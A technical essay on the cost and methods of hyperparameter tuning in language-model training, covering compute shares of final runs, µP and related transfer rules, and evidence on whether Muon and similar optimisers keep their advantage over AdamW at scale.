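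A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs, and its cost could be between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model and related ones, the share of the company's spending that went to final runs falls to 12.2%. That figure is too low, because the spending total still includes research for the excluded models.

The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that final runs make up less than half of the total. To reach half, they would have to cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax, four times at Z.ai and five times at OpenAI.

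Tuning accounts for only part of the remaining spending, which also covers basic research, models that the companies never released, and the generation of synthetic training text, which can be a very large job. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments usually leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

### Does the cost grow with the model?

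The compute used for tuning is the number of experiments times the compute for each. Larger models need more compute per experiment. If training text grows in proportion to the model, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Finding good settings seems to take fewer experiments as models grow, at least among small models. In their 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues trained models of increasing size with random settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A 95% chance of finding at least one such combination would therefore require 37 random trials at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. The effective number of hyperparameters also fell towards one as the models grew.

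Researchers have often found small experiments unreliable, possibly because they tried only a few settings and their results reflected poor tuning. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no usable scaling law in their smallest models. They saw a rough one with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256.

Needing fewer trials doesn't necessarily reduce the total compute used for tuning. Between 4 million and 134 million parameters, the number of trials fell to about a quarter, while the compute per trial rose about a thousandfold. The saving comes from doing most of the search on small models and then using a rule to choose the settings for larger ones. The largest model in this study had 268 million parameters, and the K2 Team's largest had around 1,400 times as many. *Mix, Don't Tune* found stronger interactions in models above 268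 million parameters, so it is too early to assume that the number of trials needed will keep falling as models grow.

The K2 Team's choice of training text shows that small experiments can take little computation but can also mislead. The team compared three mixes of text by training 33 small models on each, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Together, the 99 runs took at most 2.5% of the arithmetic used to pre-train the team's largest model. In longer runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored best on 13 benchmarks (40.5) when trained on a mix rich in worked examples and instructions, and worst (36.6) when trained on one rich in web text.

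The team then used the small runs to predict scores for a model with about 31 billion parameters, and the order reversed, with the web-heavy mix first at 57.4 and the other last at 55.1. The team followed this prediction, even though the larger model was 20 times the size of any used to fit the prediction and was trained on 340 times as much text. It never trained the other mixes at full size, so the reversal is untested.

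Some ideas also become more useful with scale, so companies have a reason to test them on larger models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the transformer as an example. Companies can run fewer experiments by copying others' findings, and MiniMax's higher share for final runs is consistent with this. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and both Chinese companies still spent more on experiments and other research than on final runs.

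No public record shows how many experiments any leading company has run for successive models. The spending figures cover only one period for each of three companies, so they can't show whether the cost of finding settings has grown faster than the cost of final training.

### Search by machines

Programs have long helped with tuning. The simplest try a grid of values or random combinations. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to predict which untested combinations are likely to work well, then tries one and updates the prediction. Other programs save computation by stopping weak runs early, but they can stop a run that would have finished best.

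A program can also help people decide when to stop searching. In Lourie and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 48 random trials were enough to forecast how much additional trials would help, with a range of uncertainty. Predicting how the best settings change with model size was harder. In the 2026 study, the researchers tried many formulas, and none consistently did better than assuming that the settings' effects stay the same at every size.

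These programs choose from a list of settings that people wrote. An AI agent, a language model that can write and run code by itself, can also change the training program, read the error messages from a failed run and suggest a different design. In the 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues used AI coding assistants to help implement and run some of the experiments. They also credit Anthropic's Claude with the theoretical suggestion that any reasonable settings should lead to the same minimum loss when model size and data are unlimited. The researchers checked the formulas themselves and took responsibility for the results.

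In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that companies' speed-up from using AI in their own research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. This was an analyst's opinion, not a measurement.

An agent that sets up experiments faster saves researchers' time, but each training run still takes as much computation. To reduce the computing bill, the agent has to choose more informative experiments or make the training code more efficient. If a company's chips are already busy around the clock, adding experiments to the queue helps only if they are better than those already waiting.

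## Can settings found on a small model be used on a large one?

With ordinary training rules, the best learning rate changes with the network's width, so engineers can't simply copy settings from a small model to a large one. Searching for settings on small models saves computation only if engineers can convert the results for the large one.

In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the Korean company Kakao trained mixtures of experts with widths of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, using nine learning rates for each. The best rate shifted as the width grew. The K2 Team swept learning rates for dense models of different sizes and found that the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of parameters. At a fixed depth, the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so a network twice as wide needs about half the learning rate.

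Maximal update parametrisation, or µP, is a set of rules meant to correct for the drift in the best learning rate as networks get wider. Engineers find the best learning rate on a narrow network, and the rules convert it into a rate for each kind of weight in a wide one.

### How far one update moves a layer

The rules can be derived from a linear network of width n with three sets of weights. The input weights, or embeddings, give each token a list h of n numbers. A hidden matrix W turns h into a second list y, and output weights v combine y into a single number f:

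y_i = W_i1 × h_1 + W_i2 × h_2 + … + W_in × h_n

f = v_1 × y_1 + v_2 × y_2 + … + v_n × y_n

Suppose the numbers in h are about one in size. With the usual starting variance of 1/n, the hidden weights keep the numbers in y at about that size at any width.

An update behaves differently. On its first step, Adam (AdamW without weight decay) moves every weight up or down by the learning rate η, depending only on the sign of the gradient. The gradient for W_ij is the derivative of the loss with respect to y_i, multiplied by h_j. Within one row of the matrix, the weights' moves therefore either all match the signs of the numbers in h or all oppose them. When the network next processes the same token, y_i has changed by

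± η × (|h_1| + |h_2| + … + |h_n|)

All n terms now have the same sign, so the change grows in proportion to n. With the same learning rate, each update would change the hidden layer's output eight times as much in a network eight times as wide. Dividing the learning rate by eight keeps the change the same size.

The embeddings don't need this correction. The network looks up a token's list of numbers without summing across the width, so each number in h changes by η at any width.

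The output is a weighted sum of n numbers, so the learning rate of the output weights also has to fall as 1/n. Their starting size has to fall faster than usual too. The derivative of the loss with respect to y_i is proportional to v_i, so an update to the hidden layer either moves every y_i in the direction of the sign of v_i or moves every y_i in the opposite direction. The resulting change in f is proportional to the sum of all the |v_i|. This sum grows as √n if the output weights start at the usual size of 1/√n, but stays constant if they start at 1/n.

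Suppose engineers find that 0.008 is the best learning rate at a width of 512 and want to train a model eight times as wide:

| Weights | Typical starting size | Learning rate | Width 512: size, rate | Width 4,096: size, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | constant | constant | 1, 0.008 | 1, 0.008 |
| Hidden matrices | 1/√n | falls as 1/n | 0.044, 0.008 | 0.016, 0.001 |
| Output weights | 1/n | falls as 1/n | 0.0020, 0.008 | 0.00024, 0.001 |

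In a transformer, the normalisation layers' scale factors also keep the same learning rate as the model widens, because each multiplies a single number. µP divides attention scores by the number of entries in each query or key, rather than by the square root of that number, because training makes queries and keys more alike than random lists would be.

The derivation shows that updates keep the same effect as the width grows, but it doesn't prove that the best learning rate stays the same. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that it does came in 2026 and covers linear networks. The same paper cites a finding that the sharpness of the loss surface is very consistent across widths under µP. Sharpness affects how large a learning rate training can tolerate.

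Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues first demonstrated the method on large models in 2021. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published results of OpenAI's GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took about 7% as much computation as the final run. The transferred settings worked well, but they may not have been the best for the larger model, since nobody searched for better ones at full size.

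### Depth, batch size and training length

Developers also change a model's depth, the batch size and the number of training tokens as they scale up. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025), based on work at Apple, combines rules for transferring settings across all of these changes.

Depth matters because residual connections add up the contributions of all the layers. When a network becomes m times as deep, one method multiplies each layer's contribution by m^(−α) and the hidden layers' learning rate by m^(α−1), where α is between ½ and 1. Each layer's update then has 1/m of its former effect on the final output, so the total effect of m times as many layers is unchanged. For a network four times as deep, α = ½ halves both the contributions and the learning rate, while α = 1 divides the contributions by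 four and leaves the learning rate unchanged.

An earlier study had found that transfer got worse with α = ½. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that both values of α worked, with ½ giving a slightly lower loss in the largest case among their deepest models. Kim and colleagues avoided the question by using the same number of layers in their small and large models, because they considered transfer across depth very unstable.

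When the batch size grows by some factor, the rule is to multiply the learning rate by the square root of that factor. Suppose the batch becomes four times as large and the number of training tokens stays the same. The run then has a quarter as many steps, and the random noise in each gradient is half as large. AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size, which is mostly noise when batches are small, so the useful part of each step doubles. Doubling the learning rate doubles it again, so each step makes four times as much progress, which exactly offsets having a quarter as many steps. The random wandering of the weights stays the same, because it is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. Weight decay has to double too, so that the weights shrink by the same amount over the whole run.

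In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiments, the best learning rate changed with batch size unless they used the rule. They expect the rule to fail for very large batches, where the steps become too coarse to follow the same path.

Training for longer at the same batch size lowers the best learning rate. In experiments, the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps called for half the rate. When the batch size grew along with the number of tokens, so that the number of steps stayed constant, the best rate hardly moved. This rule has less theory behind it than the others, and the experiments tested it with only one shape of learning-rate schedule.

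The learning-rate schedule may have to change with the length of the run. Researchers tried 4,842 schedules for lowering the learning rate in a model with 121 million parameters. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. An engineer who extends a finished run therefore can't expect the result to match a run planned for the full length.

### A separate setting for each part of the network

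µP gives embeddings and hidden matrices different learning rates in a wide model, but it usually starts from one shared value in the small model. There's no particular reason for the best values to coincide there. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore searched for separate values of the learning rate, weight decay, starting size and other AdamW settings for each type of weight, along with multipliers for the layers' contributions. Altogether they tuned 79 settings.

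Random search works badly in this space. Some modules tolerate learning rates hundreds of times higher than others, and the boundary where training fails has a complicated shape. If the search range is wide, nearly every run fails, and if it's narrow, it may leave out the best settings. They used a local search instead:

1. Start from the best settings so far and multiply each one by a random factor between ½ and 2.
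2. Train a small model with the result, and make it the new starting point if it does better.
3. If 100 trials bring no improvement, narrow the range of the random factors and continue.

The small model had 50 million parameters and trained on 1.6 billion tokens. The search was limited to 5,000 trials and took 6,730 GPU-hours, although the first 3,168 produced 99% of the gain. A separate search of 2,048 trials found the best shared settings, but with them the small model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss.

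The advantage was smaller after transfer. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, which takes about 420 times the computation, the separate settings gave a 27% speed-up. The paper isn't consistent about this result. Its opening figure shows a 1.32-times speed-up at about 600 times the computation, and its benchmark charts refer to a model with 7.2 billion parameters. A speed-up of around 30% at a little over a billion parameters seems the safest reading.

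The full search used about 12 times as much arithmetic as training that 1.3-billion-parameter model once, so at this size it used more than it saved. If the 27% speed-up held for larger models, the search would save more than it used in any run above roughly 10²² FLOP, and the K2 Team's largest model took about 200 times that. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues say the advantage seems to shrink slowly with scale, and they don't know whether this is because the settings transfer imperfectly or because separate settings matter less in large models.

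### A 155-billion-parameter test

Kim and colleagues applied the approach to a production model, a mixture of experts with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. They increased the number of experts in proportion to the model's width, but kept the size of each expert and the number active per token fixed. They had to adapt the rules to Muon, the newer optimiser that Arcee AI also used.

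They first repeated the width test with µP. The same learning rate gave the lowest loss from a model with 0.3 billion active parameters up to one eight times as wide, with 3.6 billion. Neighboring rates among the nine they tried differed by up to a factor of three, so the test could have missed a small shift in the best rate, but not an eightfold one.

They could then choose the learning rate for the large model using a smaller one, but they still had to account for its 10 trillion training tokens. They did this as follows:

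1. Train a model a quarter as wide as the target, with 3.3 billion active parameters, at five learning rates for about 500 billion tokens each.
2. Every 10 billion tokens, fit a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate, and take its lowest point as the best rate so far.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these best rates and of the token counts, and extend it to 10 trillion tokens.

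The line predicted a best rate of 0.000385. The full run had no loss spikes, and the finished model scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, than two comparable open models that used similar or more computation.

This demonstration is useful, but it is weak evidence that 0.000385 was the best choice, because a considerably lower rate would probably have been stable too. The researchers also fitted the line to token counts between 255 and 502 billion, then extended it another twentyfold. When they fitted only the counts up to 350 billion, their predictions near 500 billion were 3 to 6% too high, which is good for such a short extrapolation. At 10 trillion tokens, however, the fit to counts up to 350 billion would have given a rate of about 0.0005, while the square-root rule from Apple's experiments would have given about 0.0002. The Apple team used a different optimiser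 and schedule, so its rule may not apply, but the methods clearly give different rates for very long runs.

The paper also appears to understate how much computation the search took. It puts the computation for the full run at 98 times that of the five small runs combined. By the usual estimate, the full run took about 100 times as much as one small run, and so only 20 times as much as all five. By that estimate, choosing the learning rate took about 5% of the final run's computation, still far less than a search at full size would need.

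### Fitting a law to the best settings

Engineers can measure the best settings at several sizes and fit a formula to them, instead of deriving rules from theory. The K2 Team did this for all six of its models. Each model's peak learning rate was between 0.00068/√N and 0.00086/√N, where N is the number of active parameters in billions. For the model with 32 billion active parameters, that gives 0.00012 to 0.00015, and the team used 0.00015.

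A fitted law needs no assumptions about how updates behave, and it can cover settings for which no theory exists. But it also combines the effects of different causes. The K2 Team increased the amount of training text along with model size in its sweeps, so its exponent reflects longer training as well as greater width. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, add that such laws may fail outside the range of the data used to fit them and require compute-intensive searches to fit.

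Fitting power laws to smaller runs seems to work well for predicting settings when text is scarce and developers repeat it, a case µP wasn't designed for. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) tested this on a model with 398 million parameters, trained on 100 million unique tokens repeated 32 times. The researchers fitted the power laws using only runs with at most a sixteenth of that model's training computation. The predicted settings did significantly better than those from simpler transfer rules, especially keeping the settings fixed. However, the model is tiny, and a sixteenfold increase in computation is modest.

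The two approaches can work together. Kakao's method uses µP for width and a fitted line for training length. Engineers can also build any fitted law into the training rules. For example, if the best learning rate falls as one over the width, a program can automatically divide a base rate by the width, so engineers can set the same base rate at every size. In practice, they then have to find which rules make the result easiest to predict.

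### Matching loss curves

The K2 Team found another way to check whether settings had scaled properly. It trained models with 3.7, 7, 32 and 36 billion parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens, and set the weight decay so that old updates faded over about 4% of the run for the 3.7-billion-parameter model and 10% for the 32-billion-parameter one. That percentage rose as the number of tokens per active parameter fell, following a square-root rule.

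The team then divided each model's loss by its typical value in the last 1% of training and plotted the results against the fraction of training completed. The four curves nearly overlapped, even though one model was a mixture of experts and the models ranged from 3.8 to 32 billion active parameters. An earlier study had found that loss curves match like this when developers scale the settings together with the training budget.

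The division guarantees that the curves meet at the end, but not that they agree earlier. If this pattern holds generally, engineers could compare a large run with a small one partway through training and notice a problem before using the rest of the budget.

The match doesn't show that the settings were the best. The team never trained the same models with badly scaled settings, so we don't know how far the curves would have separated. Losses also fall slowly late in training, which makes any two normalised curves look alike there. And the curves give little information about stability, because the 7-billion-parameter model followed the common curve despite its 43 rollbacks. The 375-billion-parameter model wasn't part of the comparison.

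### Why does transfer work?

µP's derivation assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed while the width grows without limit. Real runs are closer to the opposite. The K2 Team's largest model, for example, had a width of 6,144 and trained for 450,000 steps. The derivation also assumes that the terms of an update keep adding up in the same direction. Researchers have therefore looked for other reasons why µP works as well as it does.

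Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay may matter more than µP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the assumption about updates holds only briefly at the start of training. They conclude that for the rest of training, weight decay rather than µP allows a learning rate found on a small model to work on a large one.

A short calculation shows how this could happen. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ and adds an update of size about η. If successive updates are mostly unrelated, growth and shrinkage balance when the typical weight reaches √(η/2λ), whatever its starting size. Each update then changes the weights by a fraction √(2ηλ). Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, saw this pattern in real models. Doubling the weight decay reduced the scale of the weight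 matrices by a factor of about √2, and changing η and λ in proportion left it nearly unchanged.

Once the terms of an update no longer reinforce each other, their sum grows with the square root of the width, as the layer's output does. The output then changes by the same fraction at every width, as long as the weights also change by the same fraction. For the network that is eight times as wide, µP divides η by eight. If λ stays the same, each update changes the weights by only 35% of the former fraction, and the wide network learns too slowly. If λ rises eightfold, the fraction is the same as before, but it would also be the same if the engineers had left both η and λ alone. Late in training, µP's lower learning rate therefore makes no difference to this fraction when λ is raised to match. Its main effect comes at the beginning, when the weights are still near their starting size and a lower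 rate keeps the first updates small. Engineers already keep these updates small by warming up the learning rate over the first few thousand steps, and Kosson and colleagues could largely replace µP's scaling with a modified warm-up.

Earlier experiments support the part about weight decay. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) found that the best learning rate did not transfer from the smallest model to larger ones with AdamW's usual weight decay, which weakens as µP lowers the learning rate. When the weight decay didn't depend on the learning rate, the best combination of the two seemed to transfer.

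Kalra and Barkeshli reached a different explanation by testing the individual differences between µP and the standard rules. In their version of the standard rules, every layer's learning rate falls as 1/n, including that of the embeddings. µP instead keeps the learning rates of the embeddings and normalisation layers constant, starts the output weights smaller, and scales attention scores differently. They tested all 16 combinations of these four differences on GPT-style models. Keeping the embeddings' learning rate constant was enough to make the standard rules transfer about as well as µP. Lowering that rate in an otherwise normal µP model brought back the instability of the standard rules.

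They compared the combinations using three measures:

- Predictability error is the average squared difference between the measured losses and a formula fitted across all widths and learning rates. For µP it was 0.0034.
- The robustness exponent, κ, shows whether a mistake in extrapolating the learning rate matters more or less as the network gets wider. It equals α − 2β + γ, where the avoidable part of the loss falls as n^(−α), the best learning rate approaches its limit as n^(−β), and the curvature of the loss around the best rate changes as n^γ. A negative value means that mistakes matter less in wider networks, and µP scored −2.64.
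- Loss degradation is the gap between the loss that a set of rules approaches at unlimited width and the lowest such loss among all the rules tested. Without it, rules that transferred perfectly but produced poor models would look good.

The two explanations mostly concern different parts of the network. Kalra and Barkeshli lowered the hidden layers' learning rate in proportion to width in all 16 versions, so their results can't show whether those layers need the lower rate after the start of training. They also raised weight decay as the learning rate fell, which Kosson and colleagues consider essential. However, the weight decay argument doesn't explain the embedding result. Embeddings don't add up numbers across the width, and lowering their learning rate caused trouble even though the product of learning rate and weight decay stayed constant.

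A fast embedding rate isn't enough by itself either. The models in the 2024 study followed µP, which keeps that rate constant, yet the best learning rate still failed to transfer with the usual weight decay. Both conditions seem to matter. In Kalra and Barkeshli's own tests, weight decay made the losses easier to predict, as Kosson and colleagues' account would suggest, but it also made extrapolation errors more harmful when the amount of training text grew with the model.

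The embedding result may be useful to developers who don't use µP. *K2-Horizon* lists a single learning rate for each model, and the rate falls as the models grow. If the embeddings used that rate too, they may have learned more slowly than they should have in the largest model, which also had the most rollbacks for the length of its training run. Nobody has tested whether a higher learning rate for the embeddings would have helped.

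Researchers also haven't settled how much to raise weight decay as models get wider. The calculation above, like Apple's rules, increases it in proportion to width, but Fan and colleagues found that the layers' gain stayed constant across widths when weight decay rose with the square root of width, or 2.8 times for a model eight times wider. Both rules may work because the final loss isn't very sensitive to the choice. In the same study, many pairs of learning rate and weight decay gave almost the same final loss, as long as one went down when the other went up.

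### How large a gap has anyone checked?

To check a transferred setting properly, researchers have to search again at the larger size and see whether they find the same setting. They seldom do this for large models, because transfer is meant to avoid that search.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Searched again at the larger size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 19 million parameters | 500 million, 8 times as wide | Yes |
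| Kim and colleagues, width test | 0.3 billion active parameters | 3.6 billion active, 8 times as wide | Yes, nine learning rates |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | 50 million parameters | 1.3 billion, 420 times the computation | No, compared with one set of shared settings |
| Kim and colleagues, production model | 3.3 billion active, 0.5 trillion tokens | 17 billion active, 10 trillion tokens | No |

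In these tests, the repeated searches covered at most an eightfold increase in width, and the training runs were short. Kim and colleagues used only 1.3 billion tokens for theirs, less than a thousandth of what their production model needed. *μpscaling small models* (2026) used settings from a GPT-2 model a tenth as wide as its target. According to the paper, much larger ratios should work as long as the small model has at least about 100 units per layer, but its experiments didn't test them.

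The small model can't be too small, because the theory describes wide networks. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues took the best learning rate from a model with 58 million parameters and used it for one with 483 million, the loss was slightly higher than it could have been. When the learning rate came from a model with 136 million parameters or more, there was practically no penalty. They had searched for 79 settings on a model with 50 million parameters, so searching on a larger model might have produced better results, though it would have taken more compute.

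Changing the architecture can require new rules. Query-key normalisation, for example, often shares its scale factors across attention heads. If a wider model has more heads, each factor receives gradients from more of them, so the ordinary rule for normalisation layers doesn't fit, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues had to derive a separate one. They also found an error in a published rule for a minor AdamW setting in the embeddings, and this error alone made their implementation fail a standard check. For mixtures of experts, Kim and colleagues increased width and the number of experts together, so their results don't show how well settings transfer when only the number of experts changes.

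The training data can change too. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used one text collection for all their experiments. Kakao's engineers changed their mix of training text after 6 trillion tokens, far beyond the 500 billion their search had covered. The run remained stable, but they could not tell whether a different learning rate would have suited the new mix better.

Transferred settings also don't guarantee that a larger model will be stable. In the 2024 study, the best learning rate failed to transfer at one value of weight decay, even when the weight decay didn't depend on the learning rate. This was probably because the larger models became unstable during training in a way the small one never had.

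## Do better optimisers keep their advantage as models grow?

A learning rate that suits a small model can fail on a large one, and the same may be true of an optimiser. Researchers have repeatedly claimed that a new optimiser reaches a given loss with about half the training AdamW needs, often after testing it only on small models. Later studies agree that the best new optimisers beat AdamW on small models, but disagree about whether the advantage shrinks as models grow.

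### How AdamW updates a weight

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the weight's current gradient, the rule is

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new weight = old weight − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × old weight

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. β₁ and β₂ control how quickly old gradients fade from the averages.

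If a weight's gradient stays the same from step to step, m/√v is close to one and the weight moves by about η, whether the gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves. AdamW therefore gives each weight its own step size, but it does not account for how the weights in a layer form a matrix and act together.

### How Muon updates a matrix

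Muon keeps only the first average, M, for a whole weight matrix. A matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and its singular values are the amounts by which it stretches them in its main directions. Muon replaces M with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which sets every nonzero singular value to one (Yi, 2026, *MuCon*). It then scales the result, multiplies it by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights, along with the usual weight decay.

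Suppose M has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It turns the input (1, 1) into (9, 9) and the input (1, −1) into (1, −1), so its singular values are 9 and 1. A plain gradient step would change the layer's response to the first input nine times as much as its response to the second. All four gradients have the same sign, so AdamW's first step would move all four weights equally and leave the response to (1, −1) unchanged. The nearest orthogonal matrix to M has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so Muon would change both responses equally.

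Computing singular values exactly is slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. In its simplest form:

1. Divide M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds one. In the example, 9 and 1 become 0.994 and 0.110.
2. Replace the result X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. This turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves the directions alone.
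3. Repeat. The smaller value rises to 0.165, 0.245 and 0.360, and after eight rounds it reaches 0.999. The larger one stays close to one throughout.

Muon uses a longer formula that raises small values faster, usually for five rounds. For a square matrix of width n, those rounds take about 30n³ FLOP, while the forward and backward passes take 6n² FLOP per token. The rounds therefore increase the arithmetic by a fraction equal to 5n divided by the number of tokens in the batch. This is less than 0.1% for a width of 4,096 and a batch of 25 million tokens, but about 6% for a width of 1,536 and a batch of 131,000 tokens.

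Muon is one of several matrix-based optimisers. Another, Shampoo, tracks how the gradients in a matrix's rows and columns are correlated and multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices that reduce those correlations. SOAP rotates the gradient into coordinates where the correlations largely disappear, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) points out that Shampoo without its running averages gives exactly Muon's update. Developers usually apply Muon only to the hidden matrices and use AdamW for embeddings, output weights and normalisation factors.

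### A speed-up that shrank

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) published the most thorough comparison of these methods at small sizes, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, training them on one to eight times the twenty tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

They tuned each optimiser separately. For models with up to about half a billion parameters, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and cycled through the settings until no change helped. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones. They then estimated how many tokens AdamW would need to match each other optimiser's final loss. If AdamW would need 14 billion tokens to reach the loss Muon reaches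 with 10 billion, Muon's speed-up is 1.4.

The matrix-based optimisers were the fastest, but their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times at the smallest model size to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, a minor variant of AdamW called NAdamW was about as fast as Muon. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but didn't perform better on other tasks, averaging 66.98 on ten benchmarks compared with AdamW's 67.15.

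If the speed-up kept falling by the same factor for every ninefold increase in size, it would disappear at around 3 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and likewise predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. But they trained no model above 1.2 billion, and such a small difference in speed is hard to extrapolate. At a fixed model size, by contrast, the matrix-based methods gained more as the number of training tokens rose, although SOAP and another method, Kron, overtook Muon at about eight times the recommended amount.

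### Why earlier claims were too high

Wen and colleagues found that many earlier studies had tuned the new optimiser more carefully than AdamW. Several took AdamW's settings from a GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as the whole speed-up claimed for many new optimisers.

Giving both optimisers identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, one alternative to AdamW, and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would favour one of them. Similarly, *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) reports that most of the benefit of a modified form of Muon disappeared when the researchers tuned ordinary Muon's learning rate and weight decay. Comparisons without that tuning overstated the gain about tenfold. The small remaining gain grew with model size,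 but the trend rests on three sizes, the largest with 94 million parameters.

Some studies also made the mistake of comparing losses partway through training, while the learning rate was still high. The loss often drops quickly when the learning rate falls near the end, but by different amounts for different optimisers. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times during this period, so an optimiser that led halfway through could finish behind. Many studies had also tested only small models or a single ratio of data to parameters.

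### Were the settings to blame?

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) responded to an earlier version of this study in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They argued that the advantage seemed to shrink because researchers hadn't scaled the new optimisers' settings properly. Using models with the same widths and depths, which they count as 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they found a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo.

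They tuned each optimiser thoroughly on the smallest model and used µP to transfer the settings to larger ones. For AdamW, µP lowers the hidden layers' learning rate as the network widens. Muon doesn't need this because its updates are approximately orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of the vectors they multiply. An update therefore changes the output by about the same amount at any width, so the learning rate can stay constant for square hidden matrices.

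Qiu and colleagues found that when larger models also train on more data, the learning rate times the weight-decay setting should fall in inverse proportion to width. AdamW's learning rate already falls this way, so the weight-decay setting can stay the same. Muon's learning rate stays constant as width grows, so engineers have to lower the weight-decay setting themselves.

When the researchers kept Muon's learning rate and weight decay constant, its speed-up quickly disappeared as the models grew. When they applied rules that work well for AdamW, the speed-up fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters. Small mistakes in these settings matter because loss changes slowly with computation. They estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation, so poor settings can cancel a speed-up of 1.4.

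This may explain part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues adjusted only Muon's learning rate with model size. They kept its other settings fixed because a single value of each came within 0.0064 of the best loss in all the smaller models. By the same estimate, that difference in loss corresponds to only about 4% of the computation, so it can't explain a large decline in Muon's advantage up to half a billion parameters. Fixed settings could matter more at 1.2 billion, where they were extrapolated from smaller models. Wen and colleagues ran a full search at that size to check AdamW's settings but report no such search for Muon's.

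The reply also has limits. Its batches contained only about 130,000 tokens, which probably understates the benefit of matrix-based methods because they tend to do better with large batches. It doesn't count the optimiser's own arithmetic or test training on far more than the compute-optimal amount of data. I find its explanation plausible up to 1.4 billion parameters, but it provides little evidence about models 100 times that size.

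### Tests on larger models

Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 8 billion parameters in *ARO*. Their optimiser, ARO, rotates the gradient matrix into new coordinates, applies a simple update rule, and rotates the result back. Muon and SOAP fit the same description, but their rotations depend only on the gradients, while ARO's also depends on the update rule.

ARO's speed-up over AdamW was about 1.3 for a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1.36 for a mixture of experts with 2 billion and 1.32 for a dense model with 8 billion. On the 8-billion-parameter model, ARO was 1.13 times as fast as Muon, so Muon was roughly 1.17 times as fast as AdamW. These results are evidence against the advantage over AdamW declining steadily to zero as models grow. They don't directly refute the prediction for 7 billion parameters, because the 8-billion-parameter model trained on four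 times the recommended amount of data, and Muon's advantage may grow with data.

Gong and colleagues took more care than most. They gave every optimiser the same learning-rate schedule and number of steps, and they tuned AdamW's learning rate separately for the smaller models. They lacked the resources to tune it at 8 billion parameters, so they used a learning rate from Meta's Llama 3.1. A better rate might have reduced ARO's lead, which makes the baseline weakest in the largest test. They also warn against taking speed-up figures at face value or comparing them directly between studies.

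Khona and colleagues, at NVIDIA, went further still, with mixtures of experts of 30 and 72 billion parameters. They trained the smaller model on 3 trillion tokens and the larger on 1 trillion, which takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP for each. They report lower losses with Muon, but no speed-up figure, and their benchmark results are mixed:

| Benchmark | 30 billion, AdamW | 30 billion, Muon | 72 billion, AdamW | 72 billion, Muon, double batch |
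|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common-sense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

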